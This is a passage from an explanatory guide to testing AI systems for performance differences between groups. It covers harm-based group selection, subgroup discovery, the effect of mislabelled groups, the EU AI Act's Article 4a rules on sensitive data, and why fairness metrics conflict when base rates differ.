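To compare error rates between groups, a tester has to decide which groups to compare and then find out who belongs to each. A comparison of men and women can miss a failure that affects only older women, and wrong group labels can hide a real gap or show one that doesn't exist.

### From possible harms to a list of groups

Choosing groups based on the harms the system could cause is safer than using whatever groups the data already record, which are usually based on age and sex. For each harm, the tester asks who would suffer it, why the system might cause it more often for some people than for others, and how severe it would be.

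Performance can differ between groups because diseases look different on different bodies, clinics use different equipment, patients describe their symptoms in different languages, or some groups are rare in the training data. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) mentions a program for detecting acute kidney injury that did worse for women because its training data were unbalanced by sex. Past discrimination is harder to spot. The paper gives the example of a program that used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients had historically received too little care, so the program underestimated how ill they were.

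Suppose a provider is developing a classifier for skin lesions. A family doctor photographs a mole, and the software recommends either a visit to a dermatologist or no action. If it misses a melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread quickly, treatment may be delayed by months and the patient could die. If it flags a harmless mole, the patient gets a needless appointment and perhaps a biopsy. If it rejects the photograph as unusable, the patient gets no recommendation.

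People with dark skin are an obvious group to check for missed melanomas, because dark lesions stand out less on dark skin and many image collections contain few images of it. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review, lists several studies that found worse results on darker skin. In one, which used 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, ChatGPT-4o was significantly less sensitive to melanoma on darker skin. The evidence isn't uniform. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested four apps, which performed poorly for everyone. They got 25.0% of diagnoses right for the lightest skin types and 18.4% for the darkest, a gap that could easily be chance with only 34 images per group.

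Melanomas on dark skin also occur more often on the palms and soles and under the nails, where they look different from melanomas elsewhere. The tester should list these parts of the body as a separate group, which will include light-skinned patients too. The labels may also cause a problem if doctors have been slow to biopsy lesions on dark skin. The confirmed melanomas in the archive will then mostly be advanced and easy to recognise, so the classifier will seem more accurate for these patients than it is. Adding a group to the list doesn't solve this, but it helps the tester see which new cases to collect.

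Different groups are at higher risk of false alarms. Older patients are more likely to get them because they have more sun damage and more harmless growths that resemble cancer. So are people with many moles, because each photograph is another chance of an error. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless moles and its errors are independent, a patient with 20 harmless moles has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

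Cameras and clinics belong on the list as well. A dermatologist uses a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light, while a family doctor may have only a phone. The clinic also affects how serious an error is. According to *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, many low- and middle-income countries have fewer than one dermatologist per 100,000 people. If the software misses a melanoma there, a specialist is less likely to see it later.

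| Group | Why performance could differ | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dark skin | Low contrast, few training images, late diagnosis in the past | Melanomas missed, photographs rejected |
| Palms, soles and nails | Unusual appearance, few training images | Melanomas missed |
| Dark skin, on palms, soles and nails | Both sets of reasons together | Melanomas missed |
| Over 70 | Sun damage and harmless growths | Harmless lesions flagged |
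| Many moles | More photographs per patient | Patients with at least one false alarm |
| Phone without a dermatoscope | Blur, glare and inaccurate colour | Melanomas missed, photographs rejected |
| Clinics without a dermatologist | Earlier lesions, and nobody to catch a mistake | Melanomas missed |

### The choices behind an evaluation

Barocas and colleagues describe a per-group evaluation as a series of choices: its goal, who conducts it, when and where it takes place, which components and groups it covers, which other factors it takes into account, and where its data come from. Several of these choices affect which groups are included.

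The purpose of an evaluation limits how many groups it can cover. A confirmatory evaluation tests a specific hypothesis, such as that a classifier misses more melanomas on dark skin. It needs plenty of cases from every group and has to account for everything else that could explain a difference, so it is feasible only for a few groups. An exploratory evaluation can cover many more groups, but it can't establish whether a gap is real.

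Who chooses the groups also matters. Developers know their system and can test it before release. Outsiders have more credibility and may think of groups the developers overlooked, but they can usually only give the system inputs and look at its outputs.

Another choice is between social categories, such as ethnicity and gender, and observable properties, such as skin tone and hairstyle. For the lesion classifier, skin tone is the better choice because it directly affects the image, and one ethnic group can include people of very different skin tones. For a tool that sorts CVs, ethnicity is the better choice because a CV doesn't show skin tone but may well indicate ethnicity. Testers also learn little about ethnic discrimination, which the law prohibits, from results by skin tone alone.

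The tester then has to decide where one group ends and the next begins. Dermatologists mostly use the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which critics say distinguishes more finely between light skin tones than between dark ones. King (2025), in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, trained lesion classifiers on separate bands of skin types and found that merging the two lighter bands could make performance worse. The experiment concerned training rather than testing, but it suggests that a single figure for a merged band could hide differences within it. Even within the majority type, people with an unusual skin tone risk lower accuracy, according to *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025). A tester who has measured skin colour can avoid the problem by plotting the error rate against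 colour instead of dividing people into bands.

### How companies choose in practice

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) studied how developers make these choices. They interviewed product managers and ran workshops in which teams planned a per-group evaluation of their own product. Thirty-three practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies took part, and seven of the teams completed the workshops. The teams' products included chatbots, text prediction, fraud detection and a tool that identifies skills in CVs.

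Every team thought of more groups than it could test, and ranking them provoked more discussion than any other part of the workshops. Participants wanted to put the most severe harms first, but most had no contact with the people affected and had to guess. Some proposed multiplying the severity of a harm by the number of users in the group, which favours large groups over small ones that may be worse off.

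They also ranked groups by convenience, publicity and commercial value. Three teams considered starting with the easiest problems to fix. One participant gave British English as an example, though its speakers are unlikely to be among those a text tool serves worst. Others asked which failure would look worst in a newspaper or go viral. This favours groups with a large following on social media. Several companies released products in their most important markets first, so speakers of less profitable languages came last.

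The people a system can harm are often not the company's customers. The fraud-detection team sold its system to money-transfer platforms, and a manager on the team said the customer decided which performance measure was best. The people whose payments the system might wrongly block had no say in that choice.

The study is small, covers mostly teams that worked on language products, and can't show how common these habits are. But the pressures it describes are ordinary commercial ones and probably exist in most companies. A written risk analysis doesn't remove these pressures, but if it records why the team chose each group, a reviewer can see when the team has dropped a group with severe harms and kept an easier one. Several participants wanted something similar, a company-wide list of groups that each team would have to consider.

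### Combinations multiply quickly

The number of intersectional groups, such as women over 70 with dark skin, grows very fast as the tester adds attributes. Two sexes, four age bands and six skin types make 48 combinations. With three kinds of camera there are 144, and with five clinics 720. If the tester also counts broader groups, such as all women or all phone photographs of people over 70, the total is

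(2 + 1) × (4 + 1) × (6 + 1) × (3 + 1) × (5 + 1) − 1 = 2,519

Each attribute has one extra option, "any", and the subtraction removes the case where every attribute is "any". A test set of 10,000 lesions with 500 melanomas would average fewer than one melanoma per group across the 720 narrowest groups. Sony's FHIBE had the same problem.

Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting both single-attribute and intersectional groups. The risk analysis can keep the number of combinations manageable by identifying those where two causes of error occur together, such as dark skin on the palms and soles, or dark skin in a badly lit phone photograph. There is no comparable reason to expect more errors for a group such as men aged 40 to 55 at the third clinic.

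Small groups can also disappear before the analysis starts. Alderman and colleagues point out that datasets often put them under "other" or "mixed", and that some data teams remove patients who don't fit a binary gender category. The tester should count how many people are merged or removed at each such step.

### Searching for groups that nobody listed

A risk analysis covers only the groups that somebody thinks of, and many datasets record few attributes. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of AI medical devices cleared in the United States, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues used a program to search for groups in which a chest X-ray classifier fails.

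The classifier's task was to detect an enlarged heart. The study used 223,228 X-rays, setting aside about 22,000 to find the groups and another 22,000 for testing. CLIP, a model trained on ordinary pictures and their captions, turned each image into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar images. Without using the correct answers, a clustering program then sorted the first set into 15 groups of images with similar numbers and similar classifier scores. The program assigned each test image to one of these groups, and the researchers calculated the classifier's performance on the test images only.

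This split is essential for validation because any search through thousands of images will find some clusters with poor results by chance, and these should look normal again on fresh images. On the fresh images, accuracy in 11 of the 15 groups still differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

| | 17 groups from patient and image records | 15 groups found by the search |
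|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% to 94% | 61% to 92% |
| Enlarged hearts caught | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| Patients with an enlarged heart | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |

The wider ranges are less impressive than they look, because the search used the classifier's own scores. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the classifier flagged nearly every image, including 98% of the enlarged hearts and 98% of the normal ones. When a classifier flags everything, its accuracy equals the share of patients who are ill, which was 61% in this group. This "hidden group" is therefore largely the set of images with high scores, and about 61% of the flags on them were correct. A tester could have learned that by counting correct flags, without any search.

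A second check gives better evidence that the method can find real causes. The researchers planted two artefacts in a copy of the data, a bright vertical line and a hospital tag, and made both more common in images of enlarged hearts. A classifier trained on these images relied on the artefacts. The search had no information about them, but it separated all four combinations of line and tag and recovered the differences in accuracy. A conventional comparison that accounted for only one artefact missed much of the problem. However, the planted effects were deliberately strong, and the search might miss a weaker one.

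The search also led to a plausible problem in the real data. The researchers looked at the images in the second-worst group and found that many showed pacemakers. They retrained the classifier to do better on that group, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on ill patients and its accuracy on healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with a pacemaker. The test set had pacemaker labels for only 200 images, so this gain could be due to chance.

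It is often unclear who belongs to a discovered group. In one group associated with heavy men, the classifier detected only 10% of enlarged hearts, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest that staff check such patients by hand. But it detected 47% among all morbidly obese patients and 48% among all men, about the same as in the whole test set. Many heavy men may therefore lie outside the failing group. Some groups had no recognisable feature. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a model trained on biomedical images, the search produced different groups, including several associated with lung disease.

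A discovered group is best treated as a starting point for investigation. Someone with clinical knowledge should look at the images, find what they have in common and write a definition that can be applied without the search program, such as "patients with a pacemaker". The tester can then measure performance on new cases that fit the definition, preferably from another hospital, since the search and test images in this study came from the same collection.

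A report should list groups fixed in advance separately from groups found by searching. The tester can show that a group was fixed in advance by dating the list before the results come in. For a group found by searching, the report should state how many groups the search produced and whether the error rate comes from the cases used in the search or from new ones. A rate from the original cases will usually be too high, since the tester noticed the group because its error rate was high in those cases.

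### Finding out who belongs to a group

Once the list is final, the tester needs to know which cases belong to which group. Asking people is usually the best way to establish ethnicity, gender and other categories that depend on how people see themselves. It is especially important when someone's official documents don't match their identity. But some people won't answer, and those who distrust the organisation most may be the least likely to do so. Answers also depend on the options offered, and ethnic categories differ from country to country.

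Administrative records are cheap and cover almost everyone in the system, but the offices that keep them created the categories for their own purposes. Amsterdam's welfare records, for example, contained nationality, which is a poor indicator of ethnicity for people born in the Netherlands. Alderman and colleagues add that records on underserved groups are more often incomplete or wrong.

If neither source is available, someone can judge from a photograph which group a person belongs to. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, tested this method with 64 patients at a cancer centre. A dermatologist determined each patient's Fitzpatrick type by asking how their skin reacts to sunlight. Annotators then guessed the type from close-up images of the patients' lesions, and matched the dermatologist's answer only 55.8% of the time. The match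 rate was about 80% for the darkest type but only 36% for type IV, a light to medium brown.

The scale is part of the trouble, because it measures sensitivity to sunlight rather than colour. Two raters agreed well when they compared patients' skin in person with the Monk scale, a set of ten colour swatches. When raters used photographs taken in white light, however, they chose shades that were on average 0.7 steps lighter than in person. A colorimeter, a device that measures colour on the skin itself, gave very consistent readings, but it requires the patient to be present. Colours calculated from the lesion images hardly matched its readings.

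The choice of scale also affected the apparent fairness of a melanoma classifier. Its scores for harmless lesions looked similar across all Fitzpatrick types except the darkest. The differences were clearer on the Monk scale, where two of the darkest shades had higher scores and so a greater risk of false alarms. With only 64 patients, the evidence is tentative, but a tester who used the Fitzpatrick scale could have underestimated the problem.

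Software does no better than people at assigning skin types from pictures. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, an AI model and a dermatologist assigned the same Fitzpatrick type to 45.7% of 129 pictures. With three broad bands instead of six types, they agreed on 67.4%. Since 81% of the pictures showed light skin, a program that labeled every picture light would apparently have agreed with the dermatologist more often than the model did.

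Finally, a tester can infer ethnicity from a name and address. The usual method combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods with Bayes' rule. Suppose 60% of the people with a certain surname belong to group B and the rest to group A. If 2% of all members of B live in this person's neighbourhood but only 0.5% of A do, the probability that the person belongs to B is

0.6 × 0.02 / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.005) = 86%

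This works only where reliable census figures exist, and it fails for many people who took a spouse's name. It is also more likely to misclassify members of group B as A if they live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to A, and these people may be richer or healthier than the rest of B. Barocas and colleagues also raise an ethical objection, questioning whether a tester should impose a label on people who never chose it.

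### How wrong labels change a gap

Even rare errors in group labels matter. The earlier test set has 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, with true error rates of 4% and 20%. Suppose 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, at random.

| Labelled as | Truly in A | Truly in B | System errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,100 | 100 | 344 | 4.2% |
| B | 900 | 900 | 216 | 12.0% |

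The measured gap is 7.8 percentage points, less than half the true gap of 16. Nearly all the damage is to the figure for B. Because A is nine times as large, the 10% of A with a wrong label make up half of everyone labelled B. In general, for two groups,

measured gap = true gap × (share of those labelled B who are truly B − share of those labelled A who are truly B)

Here the formula gives 16 × (50% − 1.2%), or 7.8. A tester can also use it in reverse to estimate the true gap from the measured one. The tester asks a random sample of people from each labelled group to state their own group, estimates the two shares from their answers, and divides the measured gap by the difference between the shares.

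The correction assumes that, within each true group, the system errs equally often on correctly labelled and mislabelled people. If it doesn't, mislabelling can create a gap in measured error rates even when the true rates are equal. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 light-skinned and 1,000 dark-skinned patients, 20% of the photographs in each group were taken in dim light. The lesion classifier errs on 30% of dim photographs and 5% of good ones, whatever the patient's skin tone, so its error rate is 10% for both groups. The annotators, however, label everyone in a dim photograph as dark-skinned.

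They will label 1,200 patients as dark-skinned, with 160 errors among them, and 800 as light-skinned, with 40 errors. The measured error rates will be 13.3% and 5%. The provider might respond by collecting more images of dark skin, when its users need better lighting.

### What Article 4a allows

Many of these groups involve special-category data, the personal data that EU law protects most strictly, such as ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle prohibits the use of such data. Age and gender are not special categories, so testers can use them under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

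Explicit consent can lift the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data, but it is valid only if people are free to refuse, and job applicants and welfare claimants often aren't. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, concludes that before the AI Act, the GDPR in many situations effectively prevented developers from using such data to look for bias.

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The amending regulation of July 2026 deleted that paragraph and put a wider exception in a new Article 4a. According to the regulation's ninth recital, the exception should apply before the duties for high-risk systems do, so that providers can prepare for them.

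Under the first paragraph, providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use special-category data if this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The official text of the amending regulation sets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. The provider applies technical limits on re-use and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
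3. The provider strictly controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's records explain why it strictly needed the data to detect and correct bias, and why other data would not have been enough.

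The first condition requires a provider to consider synthetic data, but synthetic X-rays gave poor estimates of missed diagnoses, which is a good reason to reject synthetic data for a final test. Van Bekkum notes that a provider may need real sensitive data to create representative synthetic data.

In van Bekkum's reading of the EU courts' case law, "strictly necessary" means that a provider has to define precisely what it is looking for and choose the least intrusive method that works. "Checking for bias" would probably be too vague. A provider could more easily defend estimating how many melanomas the classifier misses in each skin-tone group, using a random sample of 3,000 patients rather than the whole archive. A risk analysis that gives a reason for each group supplies much of the explanation the sixth condition requires.

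The fifth condition makes repeated testing harder. A provider can keep the error rates after deleting the data, but it may have to collect information on group membership again when it tests the next version.

The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The same conditions apply, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Van Bekkum describes the case of a Dutch dating app that, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found, had to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. The app's developer couldn't use Article 10(5) to obtain the necessary data because dating apps are not high-risk, but Article 4a could now cover it.

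This second paragraph also states that it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will still have to do so under Article 10. A hospital that buys such a system may test it on its own patients' ethnicity data, but Article 4a does not require it to. This is a weakness, since the hospital knows the most about the people the system is used on.

The missing duty may also make it harder for deployers to establish a legal basis for using personal data. The GDPR requires such a basis for any use of personal data, and using special categories of data also requires an exception. Van Bekkum thinks providers can most plausibly rely on their legal obligation to examine their data for bias. A deployer without such an obligation would need another basis. A private company could try to rely on its legitimate interests, but people can object, and if many do, the remaining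 data may no longer be representative.

### The data-protection authorities' concerns

*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) responds to an earlier draft. It was issued in January 2026 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Both bodies supported the extension in principle, because undetected bias may put more people at risk than the testing does. But they feared abuse if any company could collect data on ethnicity or religion by citing a concern about bias.

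The draft required only that the use be "necessary", and the authorities asked the legislators to restore "strictly necessary". They also wanted the permission for systems that are not high-risk limited to sufficiently serious cases, with examples. They found it unclear whether the draft created a duty to test.

The final text meets most of these points. It restores the strict standard and rules out a new duty. A recital cites tools that assess applications for public permits as an example. The text limits the kinds of bias that justify using sensitive data, but it doesn't expressly require the risk to be serious.

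The argument for access to data such as ethnicity is that some discrimination can't be detected without it. Van Bekkum gives the example of a government agency that looks for students who falsely claim to live away from their parents to get a larger grant. Its system uses only the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. None of these reveals ethnicity, but together they may be closely related to it. The agency can't check whether they are without knowing the ethnicity of at least some students. Public statistics by postcode don't help, because they describe all residents rather than grant recipients.

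However, a file that records people's ethnicity or sexual orientation can leak, or a later government or owner can misuse it. Barocas and colleagues add that some people may not want their group evaluated at all, even if the evaluation could benefit them. The case for access to this data seems stronger when a system can deprive someone of a diagnosis or an income, because people can't challenge a performance gap they never learn about. That is a reason for somebody to link errors to groups, but the provider may not need to hold the data.

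### Testing without holding the data

A trusted third party can make the link instead. Suppose a national statistics office already has reliable data on ethnicity. The student-grant agency could send it a coded list of students and the system's decisions about them, and the office would return only the rates for each group. Van Bekkum thinks providers may receive anonymised data from such bodies despite the ban on sharing. The office would need its own legal authority to link the data, and it would probably withhold figures for very small groups, including many intersectional ones. The agency also couldn't look at individual errors to find out what went wrong.

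Another option is a panel of volunteers who agree to state their ethnicity or disability and to let the provider test the system on them. Their consent is more likely to be valid than a job applicant's, because they lose nothing by refusing. The provider's own employees would be a poor choice, though several teams in the workshops run by Madaio and colleagues had considered asking their coworkers, who, in one participant's words, "type like us, talk like us". An outside panel can cover more kinds of people, but it is still not a probability sample. It is good for comparing conditions, such as two cameras on the same patients, but much less reliable for estimating how often the system fails in the population.

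The provider of the lesion classifier could use the clinics' existing records for all its test patients and ask only a random few hundred of them to state their own ethnicity. This would cost less than asking everyone, and the provider would still learn how often the records are wrong for each group and could correct the measured gaps.

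## Choosing an error measure and interpreting a difference between groups

After identifying who belongs to each group, a tester has to decide which errors to compare. A diagnostic system can miss more sick people in one group and wrongly flag more healthy people in the other, yet be right equally often in both.

### Matching the measure to the harm

| Harm | Measure | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|
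| A melanoma goes untreated | False negative rate | People who are ill |
| An honest welfare applicant faces an investigation | False positive rate | People without the condition |
| Nurses answer alerts that are mostly wrong for one group | Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct | People flagged |
| A doctor tells patients a risk that is too low for their group | Calibration by group | People with the same score |
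| A CV tool puts forward few older applicants | Selection rate | Everyone in the group |

The false negative rate is a sick person's risk of being missed by the system. Many studies report its complement, sensitivity, the share of sick people the system catches. PPV, the share of flagged patients who are ill, is more useful to the person acting on a flag. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that a doctor knows the system has flagged a patient but doesn't yet know whether the patient is ill.

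*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that calibration needs no threshold. This makes it a natural choice for a score that a doctor or judge reads without a fixed cut-off.

The selection rate is the easiest measure to calculate because it doesn't require correct answers, but without them it can't be used to measure mistakes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and university admissions, where the law may require them. Equal rates make less sense where need differs between groups. American health insurers often check that a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay, a step called prior authorisation. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, tested their own company's software for this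 step, which either recommends approval or passes the case to a person. They chose not to compare approval rates because the medical criteria for many treatments properly differ by age and sex.

They compared how often the software disagreed with nurses who had reviewed the same cases, which was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men. This is a better measure, but it combines two errors that harm different parties. A wrong approval costs the insurer money, while an unnecessary referral to a person delays the patient's treatment. If one group had twice as many delays and correspondingly fewer wrong approvals, its combined error rate would look normal. A report written for patients should give the delays separately.

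### What accuracy and AUROC miss

If 1% of moles are melanomas, a classifier that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight, but doctors almost never consider them equally bad.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the problem with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the risk is at least 10%. Accepting that threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. Among 894 women, the model missed 20 of 434 cancers at this threshold and wrongly flagged 164 of 460 benign tumours, an accuracy of 79%. It also underestimated risk on average, as there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. When the researchers corrected the risks, the model caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms. Its accuracy fell as a result,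 so a tester who judged by accuracy would have rejected the improvement.

Net benefit is a measure that takes the threshold into account:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. With t at 10%, each false alarm subtracts one-ninth as much as each cancer found adds. The model's net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for performing advanced surgery on everyone. A group's highest possible net benefit equals its base rate, so a tester shouldn't compare net benefit between groups with different base rates. It is better to check, within each group, whether using the model gives a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one.

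AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, although the model would then advise against advanced surgery for every woman. The same can happen to a single group. If a model's scores for women are in the right order but far too low, its AUROC for women will look fine, but using the same threshold for everyone will miss most of the women who are sick. The Tufts sepsis study found both a good AUROC and many missed cases in its youngest patients.

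### One score, two groups

In a hypothetical example, a score takes only two values, 0.2 and 0.8, and is perfectly calibrated in both groups. The system flags anyone who scores above 0.5. Half of group A and a fifth of group B score 0.8.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.8 | 500, of whom 400 are ill | 200, of whom 160 are ill |
| People with a score of 0.2 | 500, of whom 100 are ill | 800, of whom 160 are ill |
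| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.9% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The system misses half the sick people in group B but only a fifth of those in group A, even though it performs equally well for both groups on accuracy, PPV and calibration.

Which group is worse off depends on what happens after a flag. If flagged patients get extra visits from a nurse, B is worse off, because half of its sick members get none. If the score instead predicts reoffending and a flag means a longer sentence, A is worse off. Chouldechova shows that, among people who would not have reoffended, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the extra penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If everyone flagged served an extra 12 months, these people would serve an average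 of 2.4 extra months in A and 0.7 in B.

Equalising the error rates would mean either more false alarms in B or more missed patients in A. To catch 80% of B's sick patients, a hospital would also have to flag 480 of the 800 people with a score of 0.2. That would find 96 more sick patients but cause 384 more false alarms, and only 38% of the flags in B would then be correct. Alternatively, the hospital could lower A's sensitivity to 50%, to match B's, by not flagging about 188 of the people in A with high scores. That would miss 150 more sick patients in A and help no one in B.

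### Why the measures can't all be equal

The example follows a general rule. Out of every 100 flags with a PPV of 80%, 80 are correct and 20 are wrong, so there is one false positive for every four true positives. The number of true positives depends on how many people are ill and how many of them the system catches. Chouldechova puts these facts into one equation, where p is the base rate and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

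FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B it gives 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5.9%. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, they can't also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the system produces no false positives or correctly flags nobody.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The score's developer replied that a high rating was equally reliable for both groups, and both claims were correct. In Broward County, Florida, where the data came from, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Even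 if PPV and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, these base rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They consider three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within each group.
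2. People who have the condition get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who don't have it get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts every case perfectly. The reason takes a few lines. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate. If x is the average score of people with the condition and y the average score of everyone else, then

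p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, so y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x)

Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if prediction is perfect, with x equal to 1 and y equal to 0. In the two-score example, x is 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B, and y is 0.32 in A and 0.24 in B.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the three conditions can hold, even approximately, only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. It doesn't establish which condition a provider should give up, so the provider has to choose based on the harms.

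Equal calibration doesn't guarantee equal PPV either. Suppose a calibrated score has two values above the threshold, 0.6 and 0.9. If half the people flagged in one group score 0.6 and half score 0.9, 75% of that group's flags will be correct. If everyone flagged in the other group scores 0.6, 60% of that group's flags will be correct.

### When equal performance is a reasonable expectation

A tester who finds a gap between groups needs to know whether a good model would have one too. Pfohl and colleagues answer this for a model that more data could not improve, because it already gives the true probability of the outcome for every set of inputs. The answer depends on how the groups differ and on whether group membership is one of the inputs.

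| How the groups differ | Example | Equal if the model does not use group membership | Equal if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of cases (covariate shift) | One group is older, and age raises risk equally in both | Calibration | Calibration |
| Risk for the same inputs (outcome shift) | An unrecorded exposure makes one group sicker | Neither | Calibration |
| Base rate (label shift) | A disease is commoner in one group but looks the same in both | False positive and false negative rates | Calibration |
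| Appearance of the disease (presentation shift) | Melanomas look different on dark skin | Neither | Calibration |

The table lists only equalities that are guaranteed, and any other measure may still be equal by coincidence. Several of these differences usually occur together, and the best model is then guaranteed to have equal calibration across groups only if it uses group membership. No row guarantees that the groups will be equal on every measure.

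The two-score example belongs in the first row. A score of 0.2 or 0.8 means the same in both groups, but more people in group B score 0.2, so the unequal sensitivity is not evidence that the model is faulty.

The row for label shift implies that if ill people look the same in both groups, any model that ignores group membership, even a poor one, has equal error rates across the groups. Adding group membership improves the predictions, because the model can account for the different base rates, but it generally makes the error rates unequal.

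A tester can also use the table to check an assumption. Suppose the tester believes that a disease looks the same in men and women, and the model doesn't use sex as an input. If the model clearly misses more cases in women, something the tester assumed must be wrong. The disease may look different in women, their images may be worse, or the labels may be unreliable.

### Comparing like with like

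The tester rarely knows which row applies, so Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison. It resembles importance weighting, but the target is the case mix of one group rather than of a new site. The tester chooses something to control for, such as the inputs or the score, and weights the whole population until its mix matches the group's. The adjusted gap is then

group's result − weighted result for the whole population

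Each case gets a weight proportional to the share of similar cases that belong to the group. In the two-score example, the system catches 560 of the 820 sick people in the two groups together, or 68%. Its sensitivity for B is 50%, which is 18 points lower. To control for the score, the tester gives every case with a 0.2 a weight of 0.62, because B has 800 of those 1,300 people, and every case with a 0.8 a weight of 0.29, because B has 200 of those 700. The weighted population has the same mix of scores as B, and its sensitivity is also 50%. The adjusted gap is zero, so the distribution of scores explains the whole difference.

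Now suppose the score is wrong for B, and 30% of its members who score 0.2 are ill. The system then catches only 160 of B's 400 sick people, or 40%. The weighted population has a sensitivity of 43%, which leaves a gap of 3 points. This gap understates the problem because the population includes B itself. If the tester weights only group A to match B, sensitivity is 50% for A and 40% for B. Pfohl and colleagues also describe this pairwise version, but warn that it can be unstable when one group has very few cases of some kind.

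The meaning of the result depends on what the tester controls for. If the tester controls for the score, the comparison tests whether the score is equally well calibrated for the group and the population. If the tester controls for the inputs and the model doesn't use group membership, the comparison tests whether people with the same inputs have the same risk in every group.

A model can perform badly for a group even when the adjusted gap is zero. A provider with no useful data on B might give everyone in it a score of 0.32, the group's base rate. This score is perfectly calibrated for B, but at a threshold of 0.5 the system would miss all 320 of B's sick members. Controlling for the score would reveal nothing, since nobody in A has a score of 0.32 to compare with. Controlling for inputs has a similar weakness. If a provider collected few training images from portable X-ray machines, its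 model may do badly on all such images. The adjusted gap will be zero even if most of the patients on those machines come from one group.

### An experiment with census data

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on Californians' answers to a US census survey. One model predicted whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year. Another predicted whether a person aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance.

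| Group | People in the income data | Earning over $50,000 | People in the insurance data | With public insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 412,572 | 50.4% | 236,842 | 29.9% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20.0% | 317,534 | 39.3% |
| Asian | 151,163 | 44.9% | 104,642 | 28.6% |
| Black | 40,764 | 32.7% | 41,090 | 50.7% |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37.4% | 20,734 | 32.3% |
| Other | 8,910 | 30.4% | 8,590 | 39.7% |

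Base rates this far apart make large gaps in error rates unavoidable. By Chouldechova's equation, an income model with the same PPV and sensitivity for white and Hispanic people would have a false positive rate about four times as high for white people.

For income, differences in inputs such as education, occupation and working hours explained much of the difference in performance. Adding race and ethnicity improved the model only a little. This is close to the case in the first row of the table, where the groups differ mainly in their mix of cases.

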